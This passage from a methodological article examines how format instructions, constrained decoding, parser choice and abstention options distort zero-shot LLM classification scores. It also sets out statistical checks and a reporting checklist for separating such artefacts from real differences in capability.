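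This gives 72 combinations of model, task and format. The format had a statistically significant effect in 39 of them. In 36 of these, the effect was already present with the instruction alone, and in the other three it appeared only under the constraint. On average, the instruction lowered the score by 3.9 points and the constraint lowered it by another 1.6.

The format instruction seems to lower accuracy by changing the reasoning the model writes out. Formatted replies were shorter than free ones in 71% of cases, and correct answers most often became wrong when the format had changed the length most. Letting the model answer freely and then reformat its answer in a second call significantly improved accuracy in 42 of the 72 combinations and worsened it in two. Having the model reason in a separate block before the formatted answer also recovered most of the lost accuracy.

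Several newer closed models showed no such loss. Compared with free text, the instruction raised average accuracy by 1.2 points for Claude Haiku 4.5 and by 2.5 points for both Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano. These models have since been superseded, so the 2024 losses are a poor guide to current commercial models.

GPT-5.4 nano is also the clearest exception to the rule that the prompt causes the drop in score. Constrained decoding in XML lowered its score by 16.2 points on the science questions, 24.6 on the puzzles and 59.4 on the mathematics. On the mathematics, it filled the answer field with placeholder text instead of calculating. The same constraint in JSON changed its scores by between −2.0 and +4.4 points. Lee and colleagues think its training for structured output covered JSON and did not carry over to other formats.

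These results may overstate the problem for text classification. All three tests require long reasoning, and Lee and colleagues acknowledge that simpler tasks may show smaller effects. Their evidence is weakest on the four-option science questions, where only 7 of 48 comparisons were significant, but that test has 198 questions, too few to detect small losses.

The scoring rule also matters. The study gave credit for a right answer even when the reply broke the format. Under this rule, constrained decoding lowered average accuracy from 57.3% to 55.7%, although it raised the share of replies in valid format from 55.7% to 92.2%.

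A parser that counted every malformed reply as wrong would have reversed the result. If well-formed replies are right as often as malformed ones, accuracy would have been about 32% without the constraint (0.557 × 57.3%) and 51% with it (0.922 × 55.7%), so constrained decoding would have appeared to add 19 points.

### A proof that blocking cannot hurt

Nguyen and colleagues turned the argument for constraints into a theorem. Suppose that the prompt and any preceding reasoning are fixed, and that exactly one string, y*, counts as correct. With free sampling, the expected accuracy on the item is the probability of that string, P(y*). If the constraint permits y*, the decoder divides the probability of each of its tokens by the Z of that step:

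accuracy with the constraint = P(y*) / (Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Zₙ) ≥ P(y*)

Each Z is a sum of probabilities, so it is at most 1, and dividing by it can't lower the result. Accuracy rises if the model assigned any probability to a forbidden token at any step in generating y*, and otherwise stays the same.

If the right token is the most probable of all tokens, a greedy decoder still chooses it after removing some of the others.

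The result holds for each item, so under its assumptions, constrained decoding can't lower the expected recall of any class. But it can lower precision, because a reply that used to be unreadable may now contain a wrong label.

Suppose a hypothetical set of 100 posts contains 20 hateful and 80 neutral ones. In free text, the model labels 15 of the hateful posts correctly and 5 as neutral. It labels 55 of the neutral posts correctly and 5 as hateful, and gives no readable label for the other 20. With a validity constraint, it labels half of those 20 neutral and half hateful. Strict accuracy rises from 70% to 80% and hate recall stays at 75%, but hate precision falls from 75% to 50%, because a moderation team would have to read ten more neutral posts labeled as hateful.

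### What the proof assumes about the parser

The weak point is the assumption that an answer must be in the permitted format to count as correct. Nguyen and colleagues say in a footnote that they treat a right answer in an unreadable format as wrong. Their scoring rejects valid JSON inside a Markdown code fence, the row of backticks that marks a block of code, and they acknowledge that this may seem harsh.

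Forcing the answer into a fixed format can raise the score greatly. On the school mathematics problems, Gemma 2 9B scored 0% when the prompt only asked for JSON and 86.7% when the decoder enforced it. Without enforcement, the parser could read only 0.2% of the replies. The model could clearly do the arithmetic, because it scored 82.9% without any constraint when it could reason in ordinary text before giving a JSON answer. Almost all of the 86.7-point gain is therefore a measurement artefact. A more tolerant parser might have removed it just as well.

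If the parser accepts right answers in other forms, the theorem no longer applies. In the bank example, suppose a customer wants a refund and the model's first-token probabilities are as follows:

| First token | Free decoding | Decoding restricted to labels |
|---|---|---|
| The | 0.60 | 0 |
| card | 0.18 | 0.60 |
| refund | 0.12 | 0.40 |
| all others | 0.10 | 0 |

Unconstrained greedy decoding produces "The label is refund", which a lenient parser scores as correct. If the fixed format blocks "The", the most probable remaining token is "card", so greedy decoding picks it and the answer is wrong.

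With sampling, too, the constraint can raise or lower the score, depending on the parser. If every reply that starts with "The" ends in "refund", free decoding is right 72% of the time under a lenient parser but only 12% under an exact-match parser. Constrained decoding is right 40% of the time under both. The constraint therefore lowers the score by 32 points under the lenient parser and raises it by 28 under the exact-match parser, although the model and its probabilities are the same in each case.

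As with first-token scoring, the probabilities of "card" and "refund" mean little here because the model was unlikely to output a label next. If its reply started with "The label is", the model would give "refund" a higher probability than "card".

The other main assumption, that the constraint permits the right answer, can fail through an ordinary mistake, such as listing "Science/Technology" in the constraint when the prompt says "Sci/Tech". Nguyen and colleagues deliberately created a mismatch of this kind using IMDb film reviews. The prompt asked for "Positive" or "Negative", but in one condition the decoder allowed only substitutes such as "Good", "Enjoyable", "Bad" and "Disappointing". They counted a substitute as correct if it had the right sentiment.

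| Permitted answers | Qwen3 1.7B | Qwen3 4B | Qwen3.5 2B | Qwen3.5 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anything | 81.6 | 92.6 | 89.6 | 94.6 |
| Only "Positive" or "Negative" | 81.6 | 92.6 | 89.6 | 94.8 |
| Only substitutes | 76.0 | 83.4 | 80.8 | 85.8 |

The mismatch lowered accuracy by 5.6 to 9.2 points, although every reply was readable and the substitutes meant roughly the same as the labels. The correctly matched constraint changed accuracy by at most 0.2 points, because these models already answered the simple prompt with one of the two words.

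### Item by item on five datasets

Cook and Song counted how often a constraint changed a wrong or unreadable answer into a right one, and how often it did the reverse. They used greedy decoding with and without the constraint, and parsed the unconstrained replies by searching them for a label. The table shows the percentages of items that the constraint helped and hurt for some of their models on plain-text labels.

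| Dataset | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen3 8B | Gemma 4 E2B | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking77 (77 labels) | +1.66 / −11.59 | +0.55 / −0.39 | +0.03 / 0.00 | +0.16 / −0.03 | 0.00 / 0.00 |
| CLINC150 (151 labels) | +3.00 / −6.07 | +2.56 / −1.82 | +0.02 / −0.05 | +0.31 / −2.78 | +0.04 / 0.00 |
| FEVER (3 labels) | +1.13 / −0.19 | +0.59 / −0.15 | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.00 / −0.10 | +0.01 / −0.01 |

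On Banking77, the constraint lowered the accuracy of Llama 3.2 1B by almost ten points. This is consistent with the theorem, because if the free reply had been the bare label, greedy constrained decoding would have produced the same tokens. Apart from tiny numerical differences and unusual ways of splitting a label into tokens, every item in the "hurt" column must therefore be one where the model wrote other text before or around the right label and the lenient parser still found it. An exact-match parser would have scored those free replies as wrong, so the table would not have shown those losses.

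For the larger models, both numbers are close to zero. With a short, clear prompt, Gemma 4 31B will have almost the same accuracy on these datasets with or without a constraint. The choice matters more for a leaderboard that includes very small models, because constraining every model would widen the gap between small and large ones.

In JSON, many more answers changed. On FEVER, the constraint turned 32.25% of Llama 3.2 1B's answers from wrong to right and 35.92% from right to wrong, so accuracy fell by less than four points even though about two thirds of the answers changed. Even for Qwen3 14B, it corrected 7.47% of the answers on the SST-5 film reviews and made 8.91% wrong. Blocked tokens may not account for all of these changes, because the researchers also supplied the opening piece of JSON in the constrained runs, while the models had to write their own in the free runs.

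In the 2023 experiments by Kung and Peng described earlier, restricting T0 to valid labels raised its classification score from 34.03 to 51.31, but luck could explain most of that gain. Without the constraint, 64.61% of T0's replies were valid labels, and about 53% of those were right. The constraint turned the other 35.39% into valid labels, and about 49% of those must have been right to produce the higher score.

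Random guessing scored 42.65% on the same tasks, so replacing T0's invalid replies with random labels would have added about 15 of the 17 points. These figures are approximate because the published scores cover many tasks with different label sets. The constraint made the comparison fairer by giving T0 the same chance as other models to be right by luck, but it revealed little skill beyond guessing in the replies it repaired.

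A constraint also replaces refusals with labels, as label scoring does. The resulting score applies to a product that runs under the same constraint, but it does not measure how a product would behave without it.

### Asking for the label before the reasons

A format can also fix the order of the model's output. A JSON template with "answer" before "reason" makes the model write its answer before its reasoning. In the experiments by Tam and colleagues, GPT-3.5 Turbo put the answer first in every JSON-mode reply to the last-letter task, so it could not work through the names before answering. It scored 1.8%, compared with 56.7% in free text.

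A validity constraint that begins with the first token has the same effect on any model that would otherwise reason in its reply. Nguyen and colleagues avoided this by letting the model reason freely and turning the constraint on only when it was about to end its reply. On the last-letter task, Llama 3 8B scored 71.0% with this method but 2.0% when it had to reason inside a JSON field, although both methods constrained the final answer. Their theorem compares decoding with and without a constraint under one prompt, not one format with another, so it doesn't rule out such a gap.

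Ordinary classification depends much less on the order. *Retrieving Versus Understanding Extractive Evidence in Few-Shot Learning* (2025) had GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 label texts and support each label with evidence, with worked examples in the prompt. Whether the label or the evidence came first made a significant difference for GPT-4 on three of five datasets, and GPT-4 mostly did slightly better with the label first. The order made no significant difference for Gemini on any dataset. Requiring evidence at all mattered more on two of the datasets, where it raised accuracy by 3.2 to 7.9 points.

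Recall could have changed more than these accuracy figures show. Suppose 12 of 20 hateful posts are openly abusive and the other 8 use coded language. A model that answers at once might recognize all 12 open posts but only 1 coded post. If it reasons first, it might recognize 6 of the coded posts but also mistake some neutral posts for coded hate.

| Order | Hateful posts found (of 20) | Neutral posts labelled hate (of 80) | Recall | Precision | Accuracy |
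|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label first | 13 | 2 | 65% | 87% | 91% |
| Reasons first | 18 | 10 | 90% | 64% | 88% |

The numbers are invented, but they show why slightly higher accuracy isn't enough reason to choose the label-first template. In this example, that choice would lower recall by 25 points. The order of the fields probably matters less for models that reason in a separate block before the visible reply, since they have already processed the text before filling in the first field.

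### Adding or removing an "unsure" option

The list of permitted answers may include one for doubtful cases. Some datasets treat this as an ordinary class: FEVER has NOT ENOUGH INFO, and CLINC150 has a label for requests outside the assistant's scope. A constraint that left out such a label would reduce its recall to zero. In other datasets, every item has a definite reference label, and an "unsure" option lets the model avoid choosing.

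*LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) tested three models on true-or-false questions with and without "Unknown" as an answer option. Adding it lowered accuracy by an average of 19.8 points, and the models chose it for 34.5% of the questions. The same change made little difference on two multiple-choice tests, ARC and MedQA. Labelling the true-or-false options A, B and C didn't remove the effect.

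Some of these abstentions probably reflected real uncertainty. If the remaining answers stayed the same, the models had previously been right on about 57% of the questions they now abstained on (19.8/34.5), which is close to a coin toss and below their original accuracy of 61.9% to 88.0%. But the effect was similar when the researchers replaced "Unknown" with random, unrelated words. Choosing an irrelevant word hardly indicates uncertainty, so the abstention rate isn't a clean measure of it.

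The effect on recall depends on how the evaluator scores "unsure" answers. Suppose a model finds 80 of 100 hateful posts when it has to choose. With an "unsure" option, it answers "unsure" for 30 of the 100, including 20 it had labeled correctly.

| Treatment of "unsure" | Hateful posts found | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| No such option | 80 of 100 | 80% |
| Count as wrong | 60 of 100 | 60% |
| Exclude | 60 of 70 | 86% |
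| Send to a human who labels correctly | 90 of 100 | 90% |

Adding the option can therefore lower or raise the same model's reported recall. In the last row, people would also have to read every neutral post that the model set aside, and recall doesn't measure that work.

Models may also misapply an option meant for uncertain cases. *Beyond Keywords* (2025) asked four models to label sentences as ableist (1) or not ableist (0), with −1 for uncertain or irrelevant cases. The models seemed to use −1 and 0 interchangeably, sometimes with similar justifications for both. Without the −1 option, DeepSeek and Gemma 2 chose "not ableist" more often, while Llama 3 and Mistral hardly changed. If −1 mostly replaces answers of 0, adding it lowers recall for "not ableist" and leaves recall for "ableist" almost unchanged.

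DeepSeek also returned scores outside the allowed set, such as 0.5 for "undecided" and 8 for "incorrect". Restricting the output to valid scores would have made those replies readable without making them correct. If the model generates 0.5 as separate tokens for "0", the point and "5", the decoder would accept the "0", block the point and end the answer. The evaluator would then record "not ableist" for a sentence the model had marked "undecided".

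## How can an artefact be told apart from a difference in capability?

Any of the choices described so far can open a gap between two models that classify equally well, or hide a gap between two that don't. An evaluator can check for this in seven steps:

1. Save every raw reply, with its prompt, its settings and the reason generation stopped.
2. Score the saved replies again with several parsers that a careful evaluator might have chosen.
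3. Have people read a random sample of the replies without seeing the reference labels.
4. Calculate coverage for each model and each true class.
5. Change one setting at a time, keeping the prompt fixed.
6. Repeat the runs.
7. Check whether the models still rank in the same order.

Steps 2 to 4 need no new replies, so they come first.

### Working from the saved replies

Garware and Zisad (2026), in *When the Ruler is Broken*, re-scored the replies of TinyLlama, a small model they had fine-tuned to classify security logs. Their strict parser looked for a field called THREAT_TYPE, but the model wrote "Threat Type" with a space, so the parser found no answers and threat accuracy on 50 logs was 0%. With a tolerant parser, accuracy on the same replies was 76%.

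The replies also contained a severity rating, which both parsers could read, and its accuracy was 58% under both. The rating is a useful control because it shows that the tolerant parser didn't raise every score. The missing underscore may not have caused the whole gap, though, because the tolerant parser also merged detailed attack names into broad categories, and some answers may have needed that step to count as correct.

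A parser that reads more replies can lower the score for one class while raising the overall score. Aarnes and Setty (2026), in *Towards Robust Numerical Claim Verification*, gave Qwen3 8B evidence and had it judge whether claims containing numbers were true or false. With one prompt, which included worked examples, their strict JSON parser rejected 3,599 of 6,175 replies, but 96.8% of the rejected replies contained a valid label inside a longer text.

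Taking the first such label cut the failure rate from 58.3% to 1.9% and raised valid-only accuracy from 85.7% to 90.2%. But on true claims that stayed true after the researchers reworded the numbers, accuracy fell from 79.1% to 71.5%. The strict parser had excluded many of the model's mistakes on these claims.

Several parsers can also share a fault, so people need to read some replies. Readers who know the right answer may read it into an ambiguous reply, so they should see the reply and the list of labels but not the reference label or the model's name. The sample should include replies scored as correct, because a parser error can produce the right label by chance. If readers find no parser errors in 300 randomly chosen replies, the true error rate is probably below 1% (the upper 95% confidence limit is roughly 3 divided by the sample size).

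Two models being compared need the same check, because re-checking answers can change which one scores higher. This happened in *Accuracy Hides How Language Models Fail*, where Yang and Hou (2026) compared Qwen and DeepSeek models on competition mathematics rather than classification. Automatic scoring put DeepSeek 7.9 points behind, but after three judge models re-read some of the answers marked wrong, it was 6.9 points ahead.

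The judges re-read 70 of DeepSeek's 75 wrong or missing answers but only 24 of Qwen's 77. Since they looked only at answers that had received no credit, re-reading could raise a score but never lower it. Most of the Qwen replies they did not re-read had hit the token limit before giving an answer, so the imbalance may have had little effect. Nobody can check this by reading the Qwen replies, because the researchers did not keep the full text.

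### Where the missing labels are

A low overall failure rate can hide a problem in one part of an experiment. *Whose hotel does the AI recommend?* (2026) made 61,459 model calls and could not read 15 of the replies. All 15 came from one model on one secondary task with 297 replies, a failure rate of 5.1%. This exceeded the 5% limit the researchers had set in advance, and they had already planned how to analyse missing answers in that case. Setting the limit beforehand prevents an evaluator from dismissing failures after seeing which model they favour.

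Breaking down parsing failures by correct label matters most for recall. Aarnes and Setty tested Qwen3 zero-shot on 16,460 Spanish claims, 684 of them true. Their parser could read 56% of the model's replies to false claims but 37% of its replies to true ones. Recall for true claims was 80.9% on the readable replies. If unreadable replies count as errors, the published figures imply a recall of about 30%.

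Parse failures can also be more common in one condition of an experiment than in another. *CAVEWOMAN* (2026) tested whether models do better or worse with compressed language. In 45 of its 80 combinations of model, dataset and condition, the parser read fewer than 95% of the uncompressed replies. In one case it read only 3.7% of Claude Sonnet's replies to a commonsense test, and compression appeared to raise accuracy by five points. The paper attributes this gain to the parser, and doesn't report gains on its science test where the parser read fewer than 95% of the uncompressed replies. It also lists a Qwen model's below-chance scores, which parse failures don't explain, so checking how many replies the parser read won't account for every odd result.

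Dropping unreadable replies changes which items remain. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) asked models to report on disturbances introduced into the models' computation. Parse failures generally rose with the disturbance, so dropping them removed more trials from the disturbed condition than from the control. The paper therefore gives its estimates both with and without the unreadable trials.

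### Splitting the gap between two models

Suppose model A has a coverage of 0.98 and a valid-only accuracy of 0.80, while model B has 0.80 and 0.90. Their strict accuracies are 78.4% and 72.0%. With c for coverage and a for valid-only accuracy, the gap of 6.4 points splits exactly into two parts:

c_A × a_A − c_B × a_B = (c_A − c_B) × (a_A + a_B)/2 + (a_A − a_B) × (c_A + c_B)/2

| Source of the gap | Calculation | Points in A's favour |
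|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 0.18 × 0.85 | +15.3 |
| Accuracy on readable replies | −0.10 × 0.89 | −8.9 |
| Total | | +6.4 |

A leads only because the parser read more of its replies. The weights are, by convention, averaged over the two models. With other weights that also give an exact split, the coverage part ranges from 14.4 to 16.2 points, but the signs stay the same.

This doesn't prove that B is the better classifier. B's 90% covers only the items on which the parser could read its reply, and the unread ones may be its hardest. The same totals could come from 1,000 items like these:

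| Items | A: readable | A: correct | B: readable | B: correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 with a readable reply from B | 800 | 728 (91%) | 800 | 720 (90%) |
| 200 without one | 180 | 56 (31%) | 0 | 0 |
| All 1,000 | 980 | 784 | 800 | 720 |

On the 800 items that both models answered, A is one point ahead. A's valid-only accuracy is lower than B's only because A also answered 180 hard items and got most of them wrong.

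Reading B's 200 unparsed replies can show whether its lower score is a parsing artefact. The bounds given earlier put B's accuracy between 72% and 92%. If 64 of the replies contain the right label, B matches A's 784 correct answers. If all 200 are refusals, B stays at 72% even with a better parser.

In a real case, Aarnes and Setty compared Qwen3 8B before and after fine-tuning on claims with altered numbers. The parser parsed all of the tuned model's replies but failed to parse 37.5% of the original model's replies on an English test set and 44.8% on the Spanish one. The table gives accuracy for the original model, then the tuned one.

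| Treatment of unreadable replies | English | Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Exclude them | 95.3% / 93.2% | 96.4% / 97.4% |
| Use only items that both models answered | 95.3% / 94.2% | 96.4% / 98.8% |
| Count them as wrong | 59.6% / 93.2% | 53.3% / 97.4% |

On the English set, fine-tuning appears to cause a loss of two points or a gain of 34, depending on how unreadable answers are treated. Aarnes and Setty sensibly describe the gain as one in coverage rather than accuracy. On the Spanish set, the tuned model leads in every row, by 1 to 44 points. The middle row is the fairest comparison of classification, though it covers only items to which the original model gave a readable answer.

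Judging by the tuned model's scores, the items without a readable reply from the original model were somewhat harder than the rest. On the Spanish set, the published figures imply that the tuned model was right on about 95.6% of these items and 98.8% of the others. On the English set, the corresponding figures are about 91.5% and 94.2%. These differences are much smaller than the one in the invented example.

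### The case of GPT-OSS-120B

An especially large artefact comes from *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (Mukherjee, Bali and Sitaram, 2026), a study of agents, which are models that solve a task in steps by calling tools. The study tested whether eight models take the same steps when a task is in a different language. The set-up differs from ordinary classification, but one of the tests, XNLI, is a classification task in which the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither.

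A model had to write each step as a "Thought:" line and an "Action:" line naming a tool, and end with a "Finish" action. A single search pattern extracted these steps. OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B often wrote something like "We will use Translate." instead. The pattern found no steps in 76.4% of that model's runs, and its accuracy was below 2%.

Mukherjee and colleagues then added worked examples to the prompt and kept the model, decoding settings and tasks the same. These are the combined results for the four tests with reference answers:

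| Worked examples | Runs that could be scored | Measured accuracy | Accuracy on scored runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.1% | 1.7% | 81.3% |
| 2 | 58.4% | 44.2% | 75.7% |
| 4 | 61.2% | 45.4% | 74.2% |

On XNLI, two examples raised accuracy from 0.017 to 0.513. Mukherjee and colleagues describe the overall gain from two examples as twenty-sixfold, but their table gives 25-fold for two examples and 26-fold for four. Splitting the overall gain from two examples as before gives +44.2 points from coverage and −1.7 from accuracy on scored runs. Mukherjee and colleagues conclude that the examples made the model's answers legible without making the model smarter.

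The 1.7% score clearly did not measure what GPT-OSS-120B could do, but its ability without examples is much less certain. The 81.3% comes from only 299 scored runs out of about 14,000, and these may have been unusually easy. The examples may also have improved more than the model's formatting. Qwen3-235B had virtually no parse failures on these tests, yet two examples raised its XNLI accuracy from 61.1% to 75.6%.

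The prompt and the step-by-step procedure probably caused much of the failure, and re-scoring the saved replies could not have repaired that part. Mukherjee and colleagues instead blame the search pattern: "The model is not broken; the parser is." A looser pattern could have recovered a step from the roughly three quarters of failed runs that named a tool. But the median XNLI response was only 33 characters long, and a reply such as "We will use Translate." contains no answer to score.

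Adding examples to the prompt is therefore a useful diagnostic. A large jump in coverage with little change in valid-only accuracy suggests a formatting problem. But the new score is no longer zero-shot, so it shouldn't replace the old one in a zero-shot table. The evaluator should instead fix the instructions or the parser and rerun the zero-shot test.

The same failures also inflated GPT-OSS-120B's scores for similarity between languages. The uncorrected measure treated two empty sequences of steps as identical, which gave the model the study's two highest scores. Mukherjee and colleagues recommend not ranking a model if its parse failure rate is above about 20%. That limit is too loose for close comparisons, because even a 5% failure rate could reverse a gap of three points.

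### Changing one setting at a time

If a gap survives re-scoring, its cause may lie in how the decoder produced the replies. Testing this requires new replies from the same prompt, word for word, with one setting changed. Lee and colleagues' comparison of one prompt with and without a constraint follows this design. A change in the gap between two models then suggests a cause:

| Change | What a smaller gap would suggest |
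|---|---|
| Raise the token limit | The old limit cut off more of one model's replies |
| Allow only valid labels | One model often wrote no valid label, though some of its new points may be lucky guesses |
| Replace sampling with greedy decoding | Random draws cost one model more correct answers |

The evaluator should score each new set of replies with all the parsers from step 2, because the effect of a setting such as a constraint can depend on the parser.

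An artefact may come from a setting that an experiment did not vary. Wang and colleagues compared programming interfaces with chatbot websites. They also varied temperature and a related sampling setting for four models on two multiple-choice tests, and accuracy did not change significantly in any of these eight experiments. Yet across their full study, the same prompts scored 3.4 points higher on average through the programming interface than through the website.

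The route also changed some rankings. On BBQ, a bias test, GPT-5.4 Thinking scored higher than GPT-5.3 Instant through the API (92.8% to 91.5%) but lower on the website (90.8% to 93.9%). Wang and colleagues could not confirm that both routes used exactly the same version of each model, so different versions may explain part of the difference between routes.

A change of rank means little when models are almost tied. On MMLU, where the seven systems scored between about 92% and 96%, the two routes' rankings had a correlation of only 0.11. On a factual test with scores from about 12% to 63%, the correlation was 0.96. An evaluator should check how much the gaps between scores change, as well as whether the order changes. In the study by Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues, a strict pattern moved a model by 18 places, which is a much clearer sign of an artefact than a swap between two adjacent models.

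### Repeating runs and testing the same items

Repeated runs measure only one kind of uncertainty. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates prediction noise, which comes from a model giving different answers to the same question, from data noise, which comes from the choice of questions. If each of N items gets K runs, then

variance of the mean score = (data variance + prediction variance / K) / N

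More runs shrink the second term but leave the first unchanged, so five runs on 200 items are not equivalent to one run on 1,000 items. Greedy decoding also reduces only the second term, and the small variations described earlier remain.

Testing both models on the same items reduces the effect of data noise on the comparison, because items that are hard for one model are often hard for the other. In Wang's example from HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, a gap needs to be about 11 points to be significant at the 5% level with one run per model and no pairing of items. Pairing reduces this to 8 points, and pairing with averaging over many runs reduces it to between 2 and 4. Averaging would probably help less with one-word labels under greedy decoding, because these vary less between runs.

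For one run per model, the usual paired test is McNemar's. It ignores the items on which both models are right or both are wrong. For the 800 items that both A and B answered in the invented example, the results might be:

| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A right | 680 | 48 |
| A wrong | 40 | 32 |

The models disagree on 88 items, and A wins 48 of them. If neither model were better, each disagreement would be equally likely to favour either one, like the toss of a coin. The exact two-sided p-value is the chance of a split at least as uneven as 48 to 40:

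p = 2 × P(at least 48 heads in 88 tosses) ≈ 0.46

A one-point lead on these items is therefore no evidence that A is better.

When all 1,000 items are scored and unreadable replies count as errors, A also gains the 56 hard items that it got right and B left without a label. The split becomes 104 to 40, and p falls below one in a million. Both calculations are correct. The second shows that A's higher strict score is not due to chance, but B's formatting could still be the cause. No significance test can rule out a measurement artefact, because a faulty parser makes the same mistakes every time.

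Aarnes and Setty's English results follow this pattern. On the 469 items that both models answered, p was 0.511, and with failures counted as errors, it was about 4 × 10⁻⁵⁷. These p-values assume that the items are independent, but the full set of 750 is made up of 119 claims and their rewordings. A model that misunderstands a claim may get several versions of it wrong, so the true uncertainty is larger. An evaluator can allow for this by resampling whole claims instead of single items.

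A few disagreements between two settings can't support a strong conclusion. In Yang and Hou's study, raising the token limit removed all five cases in which a DeepSeek reply ended without an answer. With five disagreements, all in the same direction, a two-sided sign test gives p = 2 × (1/2)⁵ = 0.0625, which is above the usual 5% threshold. The longer limit probably did help, since these replies had run out of tokens, but the test alone doesn't establish that.

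Many published gaps are also too small to detect reliably with the number of items used. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, checked whether two public leaderboards had enough questions for an 80% chance of detecting the gaps they display. In the top ten of the MMLU-Pro leaderboard, 4 of the 9 gaps between neighbouring models fell short of this standard, even with the benchmark's 12,032 questions. The number rose to 6 after allowing for similarities between questions on the same subject.

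Pairing reduces the number of questions needed. In 40 comparisons from the other leaderboard, the paired test needed fewer than half as many questions as a common formula that ignores pairing. But an evaluator needs item-level answers from both models to pair results, and on most leaderboards those answers are harder to download than the scores are to read.

### Intervals for recall in a rare class

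The uncertainty of recall depends on the number of test items in the class, not on the size of the whole test set. If a model finds k of the n items in a class, so that its recall is r = k/n, the Wilson method gives a 95% confidence interval of

( r + z²/2n ± z × √( r(1 − r)/n + z²/4n² ) ) / ( 1 + z²/n ), with z = 1.96

In the earlier feed of 1,000 articles, parser A found 40 of the 50 Business articles, a recall of 80% with an interval of 67% to 89%. Narrowing the interval to about five points on either side would take roughly 250 Business articles. If Business makes up 5% of the feed, getting that many would require labelling about 5,000 articles or deliberately collecting more Business articles.

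Garware and Zisad's recall figures for individual categories are almost useless for choosing a model because they rest on so few examples. With the tolerant parser, their model misclassified all four examples in each of three attack categories and made no errors in the other ten categories. This concentration of errors is striking, but the interval for a recall of 0 out of 4 runs from 0% to 49%. Three of the categories with perfect recall had only one example each, and the interval for 1 out of 1 runs from 21% to 100%.

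To compare two models' recall on a class, the evaluator can apply McNemar's test to the items in that class alone, but precision needs a separate check. This paired test may find a clear difference even when the two models' separate confidence intervals overlap.

These intervals also assume that the parser reads the replies correctly. If it reads 60% of the replies to hateful posts and 100% of the rest, the valid-only recall leaves out 40% of the hateful posts, so even a narrow interval around it does not describe recall on all hateful posts. The bounds for unreadable replies and the confidence interval describe separate uncertainties, and a report should give both.

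### Choosing settings without the test set

An evaluator who tries several parsers and temperatures on the test set and reports the best score will usually overstate the model's accuracy. Suppose ten settings all have a true accuracy of 80%. On 200 items, each score has a standard deviation of 2.8 points. If the ten scores varied independently, the best would average about 84%. Scores on the same items tend to rise and fall together, so the overstatement would be smaller, but it would still favour whichever model was tested with the most settings.

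The alternative is to set aside some labelled items for development before running anything. The evaluator writes the parser and chooses the temperature using these items, then freezes both and runs the test set once. If labels are too scarce for this, the evaluator can split the items in half, choose the parser and temperature on each half and score them on the other. Either way, the development items should include enough examples of the rare class to show how the model words its answers for that class.

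A parser should be chosen for how often it agrees with human readers about which label a reply gives, not for the accuracy it produces. The highest-scoring parser may be the one whose mistakes happen to match the reference labels, like the loop in the hate-speech example that did best because it listed "neutral" first. Measuring agreement with human readers doesn't require reference labels.

Unlike parsing, temperature changes the model's answers, so the evaluator needs reference labels to tune it and should decide in advance whether to tune for accuracy or recall. Each model should also get the same number of tuning attempts. If the evaluator tunes one model's settings and leaves another's at their defaults, the difference in scores reflects the tuning effort as well as the models.

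Evaluators can still re-score the test replies with several parsers as a check. They should name the main parser beforehand and report all the results, including those that weaken the conclusion. If they find a bug after seeing the test scores, they can reasonably fix it, but they should apply the fix to every model and report the scores from before and after.

### What a real difference looks like

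A difference in capability should persist when each model has an answer format it can follow and a parser that reads its replies correctly. The same model should stay ahead across repeated runs, by more than the scores vary between runs. When people read a sample of the replies, the other model's readable answers should also be wrong more often on the same items. A gap that appears only with one parser or one format does not meet these conditions.

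Lee and colleagues tested one of their surprising results in this way. Asking for a structured format had improved the accuracy of GPT-5.4 nano and Grok 4.1 Fast on logic puzzles by about 4 to 13 points, and they suspected a scoring artefact. For each model, they took 100 random puzzles that it had solved only with the format and sorted its free-text failures by hand. Most were real reasoning errors, where the model had reached the wrong person or object rather than just written the wrong letter. The format apparently helped these models work through the puzzles. Neither improved comparably on mathematics or science, so the result doesn't support using structured formats everywhere.

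A conclusion can also hold when individual scores change. *Toward Better Assessment of LLMs' Performance in Clinical Error Detection* (2026) calculated its results twice, once leaving out unreadable replies and once replacing them with random answers. The same 13 of 15 models scored below 25% on its main measure both times, and only 9 of its 240 runs had a parse failure rate above 5%. Together, these findings are good evidence that parse failures didn't cause the poor results.

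Some gaps will remain unresolved. If two parsers match human readings equally well but put two models in opposite orders, the data don't support ranking one model above the other. Testing more items may help if the gap is small, but not if the parsers use different rules for what counts as an answer. In that case, the evaluator has to decide what the score should measure before collecting more replies.

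### What a report must state

How often a model gives a readable label can also depend on which copy of it is run. Aarnes and Setty ran Qwen3 8B uncompressed and compressed to about four bits per weight. On true claims that they had made false by changing a number, the compressed copy gave no readable label 17.9% of the time and the uncompressed copy 56.3%. A report that named only "Qwen3 8B" would therefore omit a detail that can change the strict score by tens of points.

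Someone who wants to reproduce a zero-shot classification score needs the following:

| Part of the evaluation | What to state |
|---|---|
| Data | Dataset version, item identifiers, number of items per class and exact spelling of the labels |
| Model | Exact version, compression, dates of the runs, and whether access was local, through a programming interface or through a website |
| Prompt | Full text, including any system prompt, chat template, label order and worked examples |
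| Decoding | Temperature, other sampling settings, token limit, stopping rule, reasoning setting and any constraint on the output |
| Computing environment | Inference software, hardware and batch size, where known |
| Parser | The code that actually ran, including its rule for replies with several labels |
| Unreadable replies | How they count towards each metric, the number of retries and any default label |
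| Results | Strict and valid-only scores, coverage by model and true class, number of runs, confidence intervals and paired tests |
| Human check | How many replies people read, how the evaluator chose them, what the readers could see and how often they agreed with the parser |
| Choice of settings | Which data the evaluator used to choose the parser and temperature, and how many alternatives they tried |

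A table of true classes against predicted labels, with an extra column for "no label", lets readers recalculate accuracy, recall, precision and macro-F1 under most conventions. It can't show whether the parser misread a reply or whether two models failed on the same items. Readers need the raw replies with their item identifiers to check those.
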